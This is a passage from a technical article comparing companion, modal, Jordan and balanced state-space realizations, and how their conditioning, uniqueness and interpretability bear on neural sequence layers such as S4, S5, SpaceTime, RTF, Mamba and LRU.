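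A matrix's condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which it stretches a vector, and it limits how much a relative error can grow in the conversion. The ideal value is 1. For the example's T it is 6.9, which is harmless, but with real poles it grows exponentially in their number. Aubel and Bölcskei (2017), in *Vandermonde Matrices with Nodes in the Unit Disk and the Large Sieve*, cite Beckermann's lower bounds, which hold for any spacing of the poles. For sixteen nonzero real poles, the condition number of V is at least 189,000. If all sixteen have the same sign, as in a stable continuous-time system, it is at least 5 × 10¹⁰. Single-precision arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, cannot carry out such a conversion reliably.

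This happens because high powers of real numbers resemble one another. If one pole is larger in magnitude than the rest, its powers dominate the later rows of V, which become nearly proportional. Among real numbers, only 1 and -1 have powers that neither grow nor shrink in magnitude, whereas every point on the unit circle in the complex plane has this property.

For n poles spaced evenly around that circle, V is the matrix of the discrete Fourier transform. The inner product of two different columns is zero because it is a sum of n equally spaced points on the circle, possibly repeated. All columns also have the same length, so V only rotates and rescales, and its condition number is exactly 1 for any n. If the poles are the solutions of zⁿ = 1, the companion matrix is a ring of delays in which the last value returns to the first place. The effect of an input on this system never decays.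 Moving the poles inward to radius 0.9 makes it decay and, with sixteen states, raises the condition number only to 0.9⁻¹⁵, or about 4.9.

For good conditioning, spacing the poles evenly matters as much as placing them on the unit circle. *On the exponential rate of the condition number of Fourier submatrices* (Shah and Urschel, 2026) derives the exact rate at which the condition number grows when the poles are crowded into an arc. On half the circle, each additional pole multiplies the condition number by about 3.2, so it is roughly 8 million with sixteen poles. *How Bad Are Vandermonde Matrices?* (2015) shows more generally that the condition number grows exponentially unless the poles are spaced more or less evenly on or near the whole circle.

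### Coefficients and roots

The matrix T also describes how the poles respond to errors in the coefficients. If a_k increases by a small amount δ, the condition p(λᵢ) = 0 forces λᵢ to move by about

-δ λᵢᵏ / p'(λᵢ)

The factor multiplying δ is, up to sign, an entry of T. When several poles are close together, p'(λᵢ) is a product of small differences, so the poles become extremely sensitive to δ.

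A discrete-time system with poles at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 has p'(0.7) = 0.2 · 0.1 · (-0.1) · (-0.2) = 0.0004 at its middle pole, so a small change in the constant coefficient moves this pole about 2,500 times as far. Changing that coefficient from -0.15120 to -0.15118 alters it by about one part in 7,500.

| Constant coefficient | Poles |
|---|---|
| -0.15120 | 0.500, 0.600, 0.700, 0.800, 0.900 |
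| -0.15118 | 0.493, 0.644 ± 0.029i, 0.829, 0.890 |

Two of the decaying modes have merged into a slowly oscillating pair. With the numerator unchanged, the response to a sinusoidal input at any frequency changes by less than 2%. A tiny error in a companion matrix can therefore change the modes greatly while hardly affecting the system's response to inputs.

### SpaceTime

Zhang, Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces*, built the companion matrix into a deep layer called SpaceTime. They wanted it to represent autoregressive processes, in which each value of a series is a fixed weighted sum of the previous p values. A chain of p delays can represent such a process exactly, with the weights in C. They prove that a layer discretized from continuous time, such as S4, cannot do so. The delay chain discards its oldest value, so its update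 matrix is not invertible, while the exponential of a matrix always is.

SpaceTime had the lowest squared error in 14 of 16 forecasting settings from a standard benchmark. When predicting transformer temperatures 720 steps ahead, it had an error of 0.076, against 0.190 for S4. SpaceTime also has a final layer that predicts its own future inputs. Without that layer the error was 0.114, so the companion matrix is probably responsible for much of the improvement, but not all. S4 remained better at classifying speech, with 98.3% accuracy against 97.3%, and trained faster, at 49 seconds per pass through the data against 66.

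Zhang and colleagues justify the companion matrix by its expressiveness and speed, not by the readability of its states. To check whether a trained layer had learned the true process, they compared transfer functions, which do not depend on state coordinates. This was sensible because SpaceTime trains B as well as A and C, so its coordinates are not unique. The observable form and the identity-controllability form of the running example have the same A and kernel but different B and C. In general, training B leaves n degrees of freedom in the choice of coordinates.

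The states in SpaceTime's first layer do have an exact meaning, because the designers chose it. Zhang and colleagues set the a coefficients to zero and B to (1, 0, ..., 0), so the seventh state variable is the input seven steps ago. They also freeze weights in C that compute differences or moving averages. Freezing these weights gave 4.55% lower error on average than training the layer.

*Chimera* (2024) uses the same companion matrices in a two-dimensional model of multivariate time series, where their structure makes matrix powers faster to compute.

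### Learning the transfer function

Parnichkun, Massaroli and colleagues (2024), in *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models*, train the coefficients a and b directly in a layer called RTF (rational transfer function). They take the redundancy of ordinary state matrices as a reason not to learn those matrices directly. During training, RTF never calculates a state. A fast Fourier transform evaluates the numerator and denominator at equally spaced points on the unit circle, and their ratio gives the kernel's spectrum. Memory use does not grow with the number of states. To generate a sequence step by step, RTF switches to the controllable companion form with B fixed.

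The Long Range Arena consists of six classification tasks with sequences of 1,024 to 16,384 steps. RTF averaged 87.7% accuracy on these tasks, compared with 86.7% for both S4 and S4D, and trained 35% faster than S4 on average. It needed 2,048 states per channel for the longest task; with 64, it did no better than guessing. Replacing Hyena filters with RTF in a language model with about 125 million parameters lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.5 to 18.0.

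Keeping the poles inside the unit circle is hard when training polynomial coefficients. SpaceTime limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to 1. This is safe but excludes many stable systems, including the one with the five poles between 0.5 and 0.9, for which the sum is 12.95. Parnichkun and colleagues partly blame this limit for SpaceTime's weakness on the Long Range Arena, where it averaged 70.3% and did no better than guessing on two tasks. RTF usually starts with all coefficients at zero and sets no limit, though its language model needed a penalty based on the same limit to stay stable.

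In one comparison, RTF and a diagonal layer were each trained to reproduce the filters of an existing language model. RTF had the smaller error with 4 states, but the diagonal layer had the smaller error with 16 (0.009 against 0.013) and with 64. Parnichkun and colleagues attribute the diagonal layer's advantage to more favourable training dynamics. The sensitivity of roots to coefficients may be one cause, but the experiment does not isolate it.

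The RTF paper does not claim that the model's states are interpretable. In the companion recurrence, the seventh state variable of every channel is the value of v seven steps ago, both before and after training. A researcher cannot use this to determine what a particular channel has learned, because all of that is in the coefficients.

### Sparse Mamba

Hamdan, Pan and Cetin (2024), in *Sparse Mamba*, put controllable and observable companion matrices into Mamba and report 5% better perplexity and 3% less training time. They argue that these forms make controllability and observability explicit and the system easier to analyse. This claim concerns the system as a whole, not individual states. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) likewise describes these models as reinforcing both properties.

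The theory gives little reason to attribute the gain to controllability. A constant diagonal system with distinct poles and no zero entries in B is already controllable, since its controllability matrix is Vᵀ with rescaled rows. Rewriting it in companion form changes neither its kernel nor its controllability. The gain more likely comes from a different path through training or from having fewer parameters.

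### Results on the five tests

With one input and B fixed, the controllable companion form passes the test of uniqueness completely. No reordering, rescaling or change of sign remains.

The companion form varies continuously with the system, but a very small change in the kernel can change the coordinates a lot. The kernels exp(-t) + 0.001 exp(-2t) and exp(-t) + 0.001 exp(-7t) never differ by more than 0.001. Under a constant input of 1, the first companion coordinate settles at 1/a₀, which is 0.5 for the first system and 0.14 for the second. Changing a barely detectable mode therefore changes this coordinate by a factor of 3.5. In diagonal coordinates with B = (1, 1), only the second variable would change.

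Companion forms couple their coordinates by design, because every variable in the chain takes its value from its neighbour or from all the others. The sizes of the coordinates also do not show their relevance to the output. In discrete time, all n coordinates carry the same signal at different delays, so they have the same typical size whatever their weights in the output. In continuous time, their relative sizes depend on the unit of time. For example, measuring in milliseconds instead of seconds makes v' a thousand times smaller compared with v.

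With several inputs, the choice of columns and the jumps described earlier return. Parnichkun and colleagues consider a version for d inputs and d outputs that avoids this choice by using nd state variables and the same denominator for every input-output pair. With 256 features and n = 16, its matrix C would have over a million entries. They judged this version too slow and kept a separate system for each channel.

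## Modal form

A diagonal A removes the coupling between state variables that companion forms build in. Each state variable is then a mode, with an equation of its own,

x_j' = λ_j x_j + B_j u

and the output is a weighted sum of the modes. The running example, with A = diag(-1, -2), has been in modal form all along.

### Eigenvectors, poles and residues

An eigenvector of A is a nonzero vector v with Av = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Without input, a state that starts along v stays along v and is multiplied by exp(λt) after time t. If A has n linearly independent eigenvectors, let them be the columns of a matrix E. Then AE = EΛ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and the entries of z = E⁻¹x give how much of each eigenvector the state x contains. With T = E⁻¹, the triple (A, B, C) becomes (Λ, E⁻¹B, CE). Smith and colleagues derive the S5 equations this way.

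The exponential of tΛ is also diagonal, so the kernel splits into one term per mode:

K(t) = C₁B₁ exp(λ₁t) + C₂B₂ exp(λ₂t) + ... + CₙBₙ exp(λₙt)

Here B_j and C_j are the jth entries of the new B and C. The eigenvalue λ_j is the pole of the mode, and the product r_j = C_jB_j is its residue. Both names come from the transfer function, which is the sum of the fractions r_j/(s - λ_j) and grows without limit as s approaches a pole. If the transfer function is written as b(s)/p(s), the residue is b(λ_j)/p'(λ_j).

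For example, the second triple from the start has A = [1, -3; 2, -4], B = (4, 3) and C = (-1, 2). The eigenvectors of A are (3, 2) for the eigenvalue -1 and (1, 1) for -2. If E has these as its columns, then E⁻¹B = (1, 1) and CE = (1, 1), which gives the original triple again. But an eigenvector has no fixed length, so we could have used (6, 4) instead of (3, 2). The first entry of B would then be 0.5 and the first entry of C would be 2, but their product would still be 1.

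### The freedom that remains

Suppose two minimal diagonal realizations have the same kernel and distinct poles. By Kalman's theorem, some T connects them. Similar matrices have the same eigenvalues, so after reordering the modes both realizations have the same Λ, and TΛ = ΛT. Comparing the entries in row i and column j gives

(λ_i - λ_j) T_ij = 0

Since the poles are distinct, T is diagonal. It multiplies x_j and B_j by a nonzero factor t_j and divides C_j by t_j.

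The only freedom left is therefore to reorder and rescale the modes. Rescaling a mode by t_j changes B_j and C_j, but t_j cancels from their product, so the poles and residues are invariants. These 2n numbers determine the kernel, and they are all that can be detected from the system's inputs and outputs. If two eigenvalues are equal, the equation does not constrain T_ij, so one can mix their modes freely. The complex eigenvalues of a real system come in conjugate pairs, -a ± iω, with conjugate residues, so the kernel is real. The factor t_j of a complex mode is also complex, so both the phase and the magnitude of the mode are arbitrary.

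Neural layers fix the scale of the modal coordinates in different ways. *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (Gupta, Gu and Berant, 2022) introduced a layer called DSS and proved that, under mild conditions, a system with a diagonalizable A has the same kernel as a diagonal one in which every entry of B is 1. C_j is then the residue. A second version of DSS sets B_j to 1/(exp(Lλ_jΔ) - 1), where L is the length of the sequence. For a mode that loses 0.1% of its value per step, B_j is about -1.58 if L = 1,000 and -1.00 if L = 16,000. The sign and size of this state variable therefore depend on a formula chosen for numerical convenience.

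S4D, the diagonal version of S4, usually trains both B and C. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* that the kernel depends only on the products C_jB_j, so training B adds no new kernels. Training B still raised accuracy on one speech task from 89.6% to 90.3%, presumably because the redundant parameters change the path that gradient descent takes.

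### Decay rates and frequencies

A mode depends only on its own past and the input. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) calls such a unit an independent recurrent module, since its state does not affect the dynamics of the others. This independence makes experiments on single modes easy to interpret. Just after a unit impulse, the running example is in the state x = (1, 1), or z = (4, 3) in the coordinates of the second triple. Setting x₁ to zero at that moment leaves the output exp(-2t), which is the other mode's term. Setting z₁ to zero at that moment leaves -3 exp(-t) + 9 exp(-2t), so both terms of the kernel change.

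The pole also determines how a mode behaves over time. If λ = -a + iω, the impulse response decays at rate a and oscillates at frequency ω. In discrete time, a pole with magnitude 0.99 and a phase of one fiftieth of a turn gives a mode whose amplitude halves about every 69 steps and whose oscillation repeats every 50. Gupta and colleagues describe two extremes for DSS. If λΔ is close to zero, the mode copies its value over many steps, and if the real part of λΔ is very negative, the mode holds little more than the current input divided by -λ.

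A layer whose modes oscillate can solve some tasks that a layer whose modes only decay cannot. For example, it can track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones by rotating a two-dimensional state 180 degrees each time it reads a one. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why it brings complex poles back to the Mamba family, whose earlier models had only real poles. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) tested the idea with layers that differed only in their poles. On this parity task, scaled accuracy was 100% with conjugate pairs and about 3% with two real poles, whether distinct or equal. The result applies to rotation angles that depend on the input, as a layer with a fixed angle scored only 4%.

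### Almost every matrix is diagonalizable

The derivation assumed n independent eigenvectors, which almost all complex n-by-n matrices have. In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues state the classical result that the diagonalizable matrices are dense in this set, meaning that every matrix has diagonalizable ones arbitrarily close to it. They also have full measure, so a matrix with entries drawn at random from a continuous distribution is diagonalizable with probability 1. A matrix can lack a full set of eigenvectors only if at least two eigenvalues are equal, and an arbitrarily small change to its entries can separate them. The result requires complex numbers, because a real matrix such as [0, 1; -1, 0], which rotates the plane by a right angle, has no real eigenvectors.

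Almost every linear system therefore has a modal form. Gu and colleagues warn that this result concerns expressive power and does not guarantee that a diagonal layer will train well. It also does not account for the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which is why S4 did not simply use a diagonal matrix.

*Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) shows how much training can depend on the coordinates. It compares six-layer networks in which A is either a dense random matrix or a complex diagonal one, with eigenvalues initially drawn to match those of the dense matrix. In classifying images read one pixel at a time, the diagonal version reached 86.5% accuracy and the dense version 72.2%. Accuracy also depended on how each eigenvalue was written. On Pathfinder, a task of deciding whether a path connects two points in an image, the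 diagonal layer did no better than guessing when it learned real and imaginary parts. It reached 65.4% when it learned magnitudes and phases, and 93.5% when the magnitudes also had to stay below 1. Apart from the limit on magnitudes, all these versions can express almost the same kernels.

### Nearly equal poles

The limits of precision appear in a system with only two modes. Let

K(t) = (exp(-t) - exp(-(1 + ε)t)) / ε

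The poles are -1 and -(1 + ε), and the residues are 1/ε and -1/ε. As ε shrinks, the kernel approaches t exp(-t), which peaks at t = 1 with a value of 0.368.

| ε | Residues | Kernel at t = 1 | Largest difference from t exp(-t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10, -10 | 0.3501 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 100, -100 | 0.3660 | 0.0027 |
| 0.001 | 1,000, -1,000 | 0.3677 | 0.00027 |

As ε approaches 0, the kernel converges to t exp(-t), but its modal residues grow without bound. For ε = 0.01, the first mode contributes 36.8 to the output at t = 1 and the second contributes -36.4, leaving 0.37. Because the output is the small difference between two large contributions, removing either mode changes it about a hundredfold, and a researcher who saw this might wrongly conclude that each mode has a large and separate role. Raising the first residue by 1% doubles the output at t = 1. In single precision, reducing ε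 below about 0.0005 no longer brings the computed kernel closer to t exp(-t), because the rounding errors, multiplied by the residues, become as large as the remaining difference.

*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* states the general result that diagonal systems can approximate the output of any system with a constant A over any fixed finite run, although their coordinates and parameters need not converge.

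### The Jordan form

Better coordinates for this system are z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₁ - x₂)/ε. With B = (1, 1) in the modal form, they give

A = [-1, 0; 1, -(1 + ε)], B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1)

No entry is large when ε is small, and the system is still well defined at ε = 0. In that case, the first variable decays at rate 1 and feeds the second, which also decays at rate 1, and the kernel is exactly t exp(-t). But the matrix A then has eigenvectors in only one direction, (0, 1), so it has no modal form.

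This A is a Jordan block, a matrix with one repeated eigenvalue on the diagonal and ones just above or below it (many textbooks put them above). Every complex square matrix is similar to a block-diagonal matrix of Jordan blocks, called its Jordan form, which is unique up to the order of the blocks. A diagonal matrix is a Jordan form whose blocks all have size 1. A block of size m with eigenvalue λ can contribute the terms exp(λt), t exp(λt), …, tᵐ⁻¹ exp(λt) to the kernel.

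Mechanical systems pass through a Jordan block when their damping changes. An example is a mass on a spring with x'' + 2ζx' + x = u and the position as output. The mass oscillates when ζ is below 1 and returns to rest without oscillating when ζ is above 1. Liang and Song use the same equation to compare oscillating and non-oscillating layers.

| Damping ratio ζ | Poles | Residues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | -0.986, -1.014 | 35.4, -35.4 |
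| 1 | -1, twice | none, since the kernel is t exp(-t) |
| 0.9999 | -1.000 + 0.014i, -1.000 - 0.014i | -35.4i, 35.4i |

The three masses move almost identically. In companion form, whose coordinates are position and velocity, only one matrix entry changes, from -2.0002 to -1.9998. In modal form, however, two real decaying modes become an oscillating pair.

Computing the Jordan form when the modal form fails is unreliable with rounded numbers, because the block sizes depend on whether eigenvalues are exactly equal. Take a 16 × 16 Jordan block with ones above the diagonal. Adding 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of double precision, to its bottom-left entry spreads the sixteen equal eigenvalues around a circle of radius 0.1 centered on their original value. The perturbed matrix has sixteen distinct eigenvalues, so its Jordan form is diagonal. The stored entries alone therefore don't determine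 whether the intended matrix had one block or sixteen.

### Layers with a diagonal A

Several neural layers avoid these computations by making A diagonal from the start. One is the linear recurrent unit (LRU), the design that Orvieto and colleagues arrived at.

| Layer | Poles | Input weights B |
|---|---|---|
| DSS | complex, with one set for all channels and a time scale for each | set by a formula |
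| S4D | complex, with a separate system for each channel | usually learned |
| S5 | complex, with one system for all channels | learned |
| LRU | complex, with one system for all channels | learned, with an extra learned scale for each mode |
| Mamba | real by default, with a separate set for each channel | a function of the current input |

In *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), the output weights C and the step size Δ also depend on the current input. The poles in A are constant, but a mode shrinks by the factor exp(Δλ_j) at each step, so it can decay quickly at one input and slowly at the next. Its residue is not a single number either, because the weight of an earlier input combines B_j from the step when that input entered the state with C_j from the step when the state is read. Mamba-2 gives all modes within a head (a group of channels) the same pole. Mamba-3 has complex poles and represents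 each conjugate pair as a two-by-two rotation with decay.

If A changes from step to step, a modal form requires one set of axes that diagonalizes every A that can occur. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* shows that such axes exist exactly when each of these matrices is diagonalizable and any two of them commute. The recurrent layer DeltaNet uses the matrix I - βkkᵀ at each step, where the vector k depends on the input. Each of these matrices is symmetric and therefore diagonalizable, but matrices with different k generally do not commute, so DeltaNet has no modal form. DeltaProduct and RWKV-7 generally have none either. A trained S4 channel has a modal form if its learned A is diagonalizable.

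S5 imposes a diagonal A instead of diagonalizing an existing one. It learns Λ, E⁻¹B and CE directly, so it does not need to compute E after initialization and has no earlier coordinates to convert back to. Analysing a trained S4 layer in modal form, however, requires calculating its eigenvectors, and if these are nearly parallel, the conversion magnifies rounding errors. In the coordinates z₁ and z₂ above, the eigenvectors for ε = 0.01 are (0.01, 1) and (0, 1), about half a degree apart. Imposing a diagonal A avoids this conversion, but training can still push two poles close together and give them large residues that cancel.

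### Results on the five tests

The modal form is nearly unique when the poles are distinct, because the modes cannot mix and only their scaling and order remain free. Setting every entry of B to one fixes the scaling, and sorting the modes by decay rate fixes the order. However, two modes swap labels whenever the decay rate of one passes that of the other.

The stability of modal coordinates depends on the distance between the poles. Well-separated poles with substantial residues move smoothly as the system changes, but near a repeated pole the coordinates are unstable under any scaling. A mode with a tiny residue is also hard to locate, but the error stays within that mode, unlike in companion form.

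The modal form completely decouples the dynamics, so no mode acts on another. The values of the modes can still be strongly correlated, because all of them receive the same input. If the input to the running example is white noise, a signal whose values at different times are unrelated, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.94, so the value of one largely determines the value of the other.

The size of a modal coordinate does not show how relevant the mode is, because the coordinate's scale is a convention. In discrete time with B_j = 1, white noise gives a mode with pole 0.99 about six times the typical size of one with pole 0.5, whatever their output weights. The LRU initially multiplies each mode's input by √(1 - |λ_j|²), which makes these sizes equal and therefore uninformative. The residue is a better guide because it is invariant, but it ignores how long a mode lasts. Dividing the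 residue's magnitude by the decay rate bounds how much removing the mode can change the output when the input's magnitude never exceeds 1. For the nearly equal poles with ε = 0.01, this bound is about 100 for each mode, although removing both would change the output by at most 1.

The form extends easily to several inputs and outputs. Each mode then has a row of B and a column of C, and its residue, the matrix product of the column and the row, is invariant. The form requires no choice among columns of the controllability matrix, but layers such as S5 still require a choice of sign or phase for each mode. A minimal system with several inputs and outputs can also contain two modes with the same pole, and a change of coordinates that mixes them does not change the layer's output.

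## Balanced form

The axes of the balanced form depend on how strongly the input drives each direction in the state space and how strongly each direction shows in the output. Both are measured over the whole state space, so they account for cancellation between modes, which ranking modes one at a time by residue and decay rate misses.

### The two Gramians

For a stable system, the controllability Gramian P and the observability Gramian Q are

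P = ∫ exp(tA) BBᵀ exp(tAᵀ) dt

Q = ∫ exp(tAᵀ) CᵀC exp(tA) dt

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. The vector exp(tA)B is the state at time t after a unit impulse, so P adds up the products of the state variables along the impulse response. It is also the covariance matrix of the state when the input is white noise of unit strength. Ezoe and Sato (2024), in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, explain both matrices in terms of energy, the integral of a squared signal. Driving the system from rest to a state x takes an input energy of at least xᵀP⁻¹x, and a system left alone in state x releases an output energy of xᵀQx.

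There is a way to find P and Q without integrating. By the product rule, the integrand F of P satisfies F' = AF + FAᵀ. F starts at BBᵀ and decays to zero, so integrating both sides gives

AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0

and the same argument gives AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0. These are Lyapunov equations, which are linear in the entries of P and Q. If A is diagonal with real poles, each entry has its own equation, with the solution P_ij = -B_iB_j/(λ_i + λ_j). The formula for Q_ij has C in place of B. For the running example,

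P = Q = [1/2, 1/3; 1/3, 1/4]

The two Gramians agree here because A is symmetric and B and C have the same entries. The second triple, with A = [1, -3; 2, -4], has P = [6.75, 4.92; 4.92, 3.58] and Q = [0.17, -0.33; -0.33, 0.75]. The change z = Tx turns P into TPTᵀ and Q into (T⁻¹)ᵀQT⁻¹. If we multiply one variable by ten, its diagonal entry grows a hundredfold in P and shrinks a hundredfold in Q. The product PQ becomes T(PQ)T⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The square roots of these eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ... ≥ σₙ, which are 0.731 and 0.019 for both triples.

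The Hankel singular values are the singular values of the Hankel operator, which maps the input before time zero to the output after it, with no further input. The output at time t is the integral of K(t + s) u(-s) over all positive s, so the operator depends only on the kernel. The past input affects the later output only through the n numbers of the state at time zero, and the singular values measure how much each direction of the state contributes to this effect.

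### The balancing algorithm

A balanced realization is one in which both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix Σ, with the Hankel singular values on its diagonal. Feng, in *Model Reduction for Dynamical Systems*, gives the required change of coordinates in a single theorem:

1. Solve the two Lyapunov equations for P and Q.
2. Factor them as P = SᵀS and Q = RᵀR, for instance with triangular S and R.
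3. Compute the singular value decomposition SRᵀ = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with its entries in descending order.
4. Set T = Σ^(-1/2) VᵀR.

Substitution confirms that this works for P:

TPTᵀ = Σ^(-1/2) Vᵀ (RSᵀ)(SRᵀ) V Σ^(-1/2) = Σ^(-1/2) Σ² Σ^(-1/2) = Σ

The inverse of T is SᵀUΣ^(-1/2), and the same calculation with this inverse turns Q into Σ. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, derive a variant that factors only Q.

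In the running example P and Q are already equal, so T only has to rotate the axes onto their eigenvectors:

z₁ = 0.822x₁ + 0.570x₂, z₂ = -0.570x₁ + 0.822x₂

A = [-1.324, -0.468; -0.468, -1.676], B = (1.392, 0.252), C = (1.392, 0.252)

The first coordinate accounts for 0.731 of a total of 0.750, or about 97%. It is a mixture of the slow and fast modes.

Keeping only z₁ gives the kernel 1.936 exp(-1.324t), whose decay rate matches neither mode's. Under a constant input of 1, this one-state system settles at 1.462, close to the full system's 1.5, while the slow mode alone would settle at 1. By a standard bound, dropping balanced coordinates changes the response at any frequency by at most twice the sum of their Hankel singular values. Here the bound is 0.038, which equals the gap between 1.5 and 1.462. The single direction that best summarizes this system therefore does not correspond to a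 single time scale, and a researcher looking for time scales would need the modal axes.

### From Moore to Ober

Moore (1981) developed balancing in *Principal component analysis in linear systems* to deal with a weakness in Kalman's theory of minimal realizations. That theory divides the state space into exact subspaces, such as the controllable subspace, and an arbitrarily small change in the matrices can alter their dimensions. For instance, the running example has a non-minimal version with a third variable that decays at rate 5 and has zero weight in the output. If that weight is changed to 10⁻⁹, the system becomes observable and its minimal realization has three states instead of two. However, the third Hankel singular value is only about 8 × 10⁻¹², so the balanced form shows that the system has barely changed.

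Moore used the singular value decomposition to find the principal components of a system's responses to test inputs. In the resulting coordinates, which Moore called "internally balanced", one can replace the exact controllable and unobservable subspaces with approximate ones.

Balancing alone leaves some choice of state coordinates. Kabamba (1985) showed in *Balanced forms* that balanced forms are canonical for stable minimal systems with distinct Hankel singular values. Ober (1987) constructed a canonical form in *Balanced realizations* for all stable minimal systems of a given order, including those with several inputs and outputs. Chou and Maciejowski (1997) credit Ober with the first complete explicit parametrization in *System Identification Using Balanced Parameterizations*.

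For one input, one output and distinct singular values, Ober's form is short enough to write out:

B_i = b_i, C_i = s_i b_i, A_ij = -b_i b_j / (σ_j + s_i s_j σ_i)

Each b_i is positive and each s_i is 1 or -1. These formulas follow from the Lyapunov equations with P = Q = Σ. *A new balanced canonical form for stable multivariable systems* (Hanzon, 1993) solves these equations block by block. The kernel determines the signs s_i, so they can't be chosen freely. The remaining parameters are n singular values and n entries b_i, the same number as the poles and residues of the modal form. In the running example, both signs are positive and A₁₂ = -(1.392 × 0.252)/0.750 = -0.468, as before.

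### Signs and rotations

Suppose T connects two balanced realizations of the same kernel, both with their singular values in descending order. The product PQ equals Σ² in both, so TΣ² = Σ²T, and comparing entries gives

(σ_i² - σ_j²) T_ij = 0

T can therefore mix two coordinates only if their singular values are equal. Within a group of equal values, Σ is a multiple of the identity, so TΣTᵀ = Σ reduces to TTᵀ = I, and T can apply any rotation or reflection to those coordinates. A coordinate with a distinct singular value can only change sign. The balanced form therefore fixes the scale of each coordinate, unlike the modal form. To fix the signs as well, Chou and Maciejowski make the first nonzero entry in each row of B positive.

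Lossless systems, which pass every frequency at full strength and alter only the timing, are the extreme case because all their Hankel singular values are equal. Any rotation of a balanced realization is therefore also balanced, and the state variables are all equally relevant, so their relevance can't be used to choose one set of axes. Ober's form still selects one, in which the input enters only the first variable and A is tridiagonal, so each variable interacts only with its neighbours (Olivi, Hanzon and Peeters, *Lossless scalar functions*).

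### White noise and other weightings

The Gramian P weights all input frequencies equally, and Q weights all output frequencies equally. Both are integrals over infinite time and converge only if every mode decays, but a neural network processes sequences of limited length. For example, a discrete-time mode with pole 0.9999 and B = 1 has an entry of about 5,000 in P, but its variance under white noise reaches only about 900 on a sequence of 1,000 steps.

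One can replace P with the state covariance under another input, and Q with the energy of the filtered output. The table shows how the coordinates in the running example respond. There, "slow" means noise whose autocorrelation at delay τ falls as exp(-0.1τ), or an output smoothed by a filter that decays at rate 0.1. Each coordinate is rescaled so that x₁ has weight 1.

| Input | Output | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
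|---|---|---|---|
| White | All frequencies | x₁ + 0.69x₂ | x₁ - 1.44x₂ |
| Slow | All frequencies | x₁ + 0.69x₂ | x₁ - 1.96x₂ |
| White | Mostly slow part | x₁ + 0.51x₂ | x₁ - 1.45x₂ |

Slow noise barely changes the first coordinate but moves the second toward x₁ - 2x₂, which is zero whenever the system has settled under a constant input. Smoothing the output mainly changes the first coordinate. The kernel is the same in all three rows, so the balanced axes also depend on which signals one considers typical and which errors one considers serious.

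### Hankel singular values in deep layers

Two groups have computed Hankel singular values in neural state-space layers. In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) trained networks of four or six layers modelled on S5. In their version, A consists of two-by-two rotations with decay, as in Mamba-3. The five tasks included handwritten digits, film reviews read character by character and grayscale photographs read pixel by pixel. The layers for the photographs were the largest, with 384 state variables.

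Under ordinary training, the singular values declined slowly from largest to smallest, so no small group of directions dominated. When Schwerdtner and colleagues added the sum of the singular values to the training loss as a penalty, the decline was much steeper on every task except the shorter of two path-tracing tasks. No linear change of coordinates can alter these values, so the slow decline is a property of the trained layers. On the digits, removing 80% of the balanced coordinates left accuracy at 98.9% with the penalty but about 11% without it.

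In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) tracked the singular values of LRU layers during training. The values changed shape at first, but usually within a few thousand steps they settled into an order that they largely kept. To shrink the layers, the researchers repeatedly removed the coordinates with the smallest values early in training, each time keeping enough to preserve a fixed share of the total. On greyscale sequential CIFAR-10 images, with up to four cuts, layers of 384 states ended with about 327 when each cut preserved 98% of the total, and about 93 when each preserved 90%. If there were four cuts at 90% and the values stayed fixed between them, those 93 directions would hold about two thirds of the original total. That is a much flatter distribution than in the running example, where one of the two directions holds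 97%.

Calculating the balanced form of a trained layer is therefore feasible at these sizes. With a solver adapted to the layers' block structure, Schwerdtner and colleagues could compute the singular values at every training step, though training then took 1.12 to 1.59 times as long. Both groups used the balanced coordinates only for analysis. They converted the reduced layers back to diagonal form for speed, and the finished networks ran in that form. Ordinary training doesn't produce balanced coordinates, although weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can create a different kind of balance between B and C.

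The inputs inside these networks probably don't resemble white noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the first layer receives a strongly correlated sequence. Later layers receive signals that earlier kernels have filtered. Schwerdtner and colleagues apply batch normalization before each layer, which standardizes the mean and variance of each feature but doesn't remove correlations between time steps or between features. Correlations between features also matter for an S5 layer with hundreds of inputs, because P is computed as if all inputs were independent and equally strong. One could instead measure the covariance of the states on real data, but the balanced axes would then depend on the dataset as well as the layer.

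The output raises a similar problem. In the DSS layers that Ezoe and Sato study, each channel's output passes through GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. An error of 0.1 in the linear output changes the result by about 0.1 when that output is 3, and by about 0.001 when it is -3. Q weights both errors equally. Q also doesn't reflect whether later layers use a channel, so a channel they ignore can still have large singular values.

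### Results on the five tests

The balanced form is unique up to signs when the singular values are distinct, and Ober's form fixes the signs too.

The balanced form has good stability in the case where the modal form fails. For the earlier kernel with two nearly equal poles, (exp(-t) - exp(-(1 + ε)t))/ε, the Hankel singular values are 0.598 and 0.103 at ε = 0.01, and 0.604 and 0.104 at ε = 0. The balanced matrices change just as smoothly. Chou and Maciejowski add that, of all realizations of a kernel, the balanced one is furthest from losing controllability or observability, as measured by the smaller of the two Gramians' smallest eigenvalues. In the running example, that eigenvalue is 0.019 in balanced coordinates and 0.0013 for the second triple.

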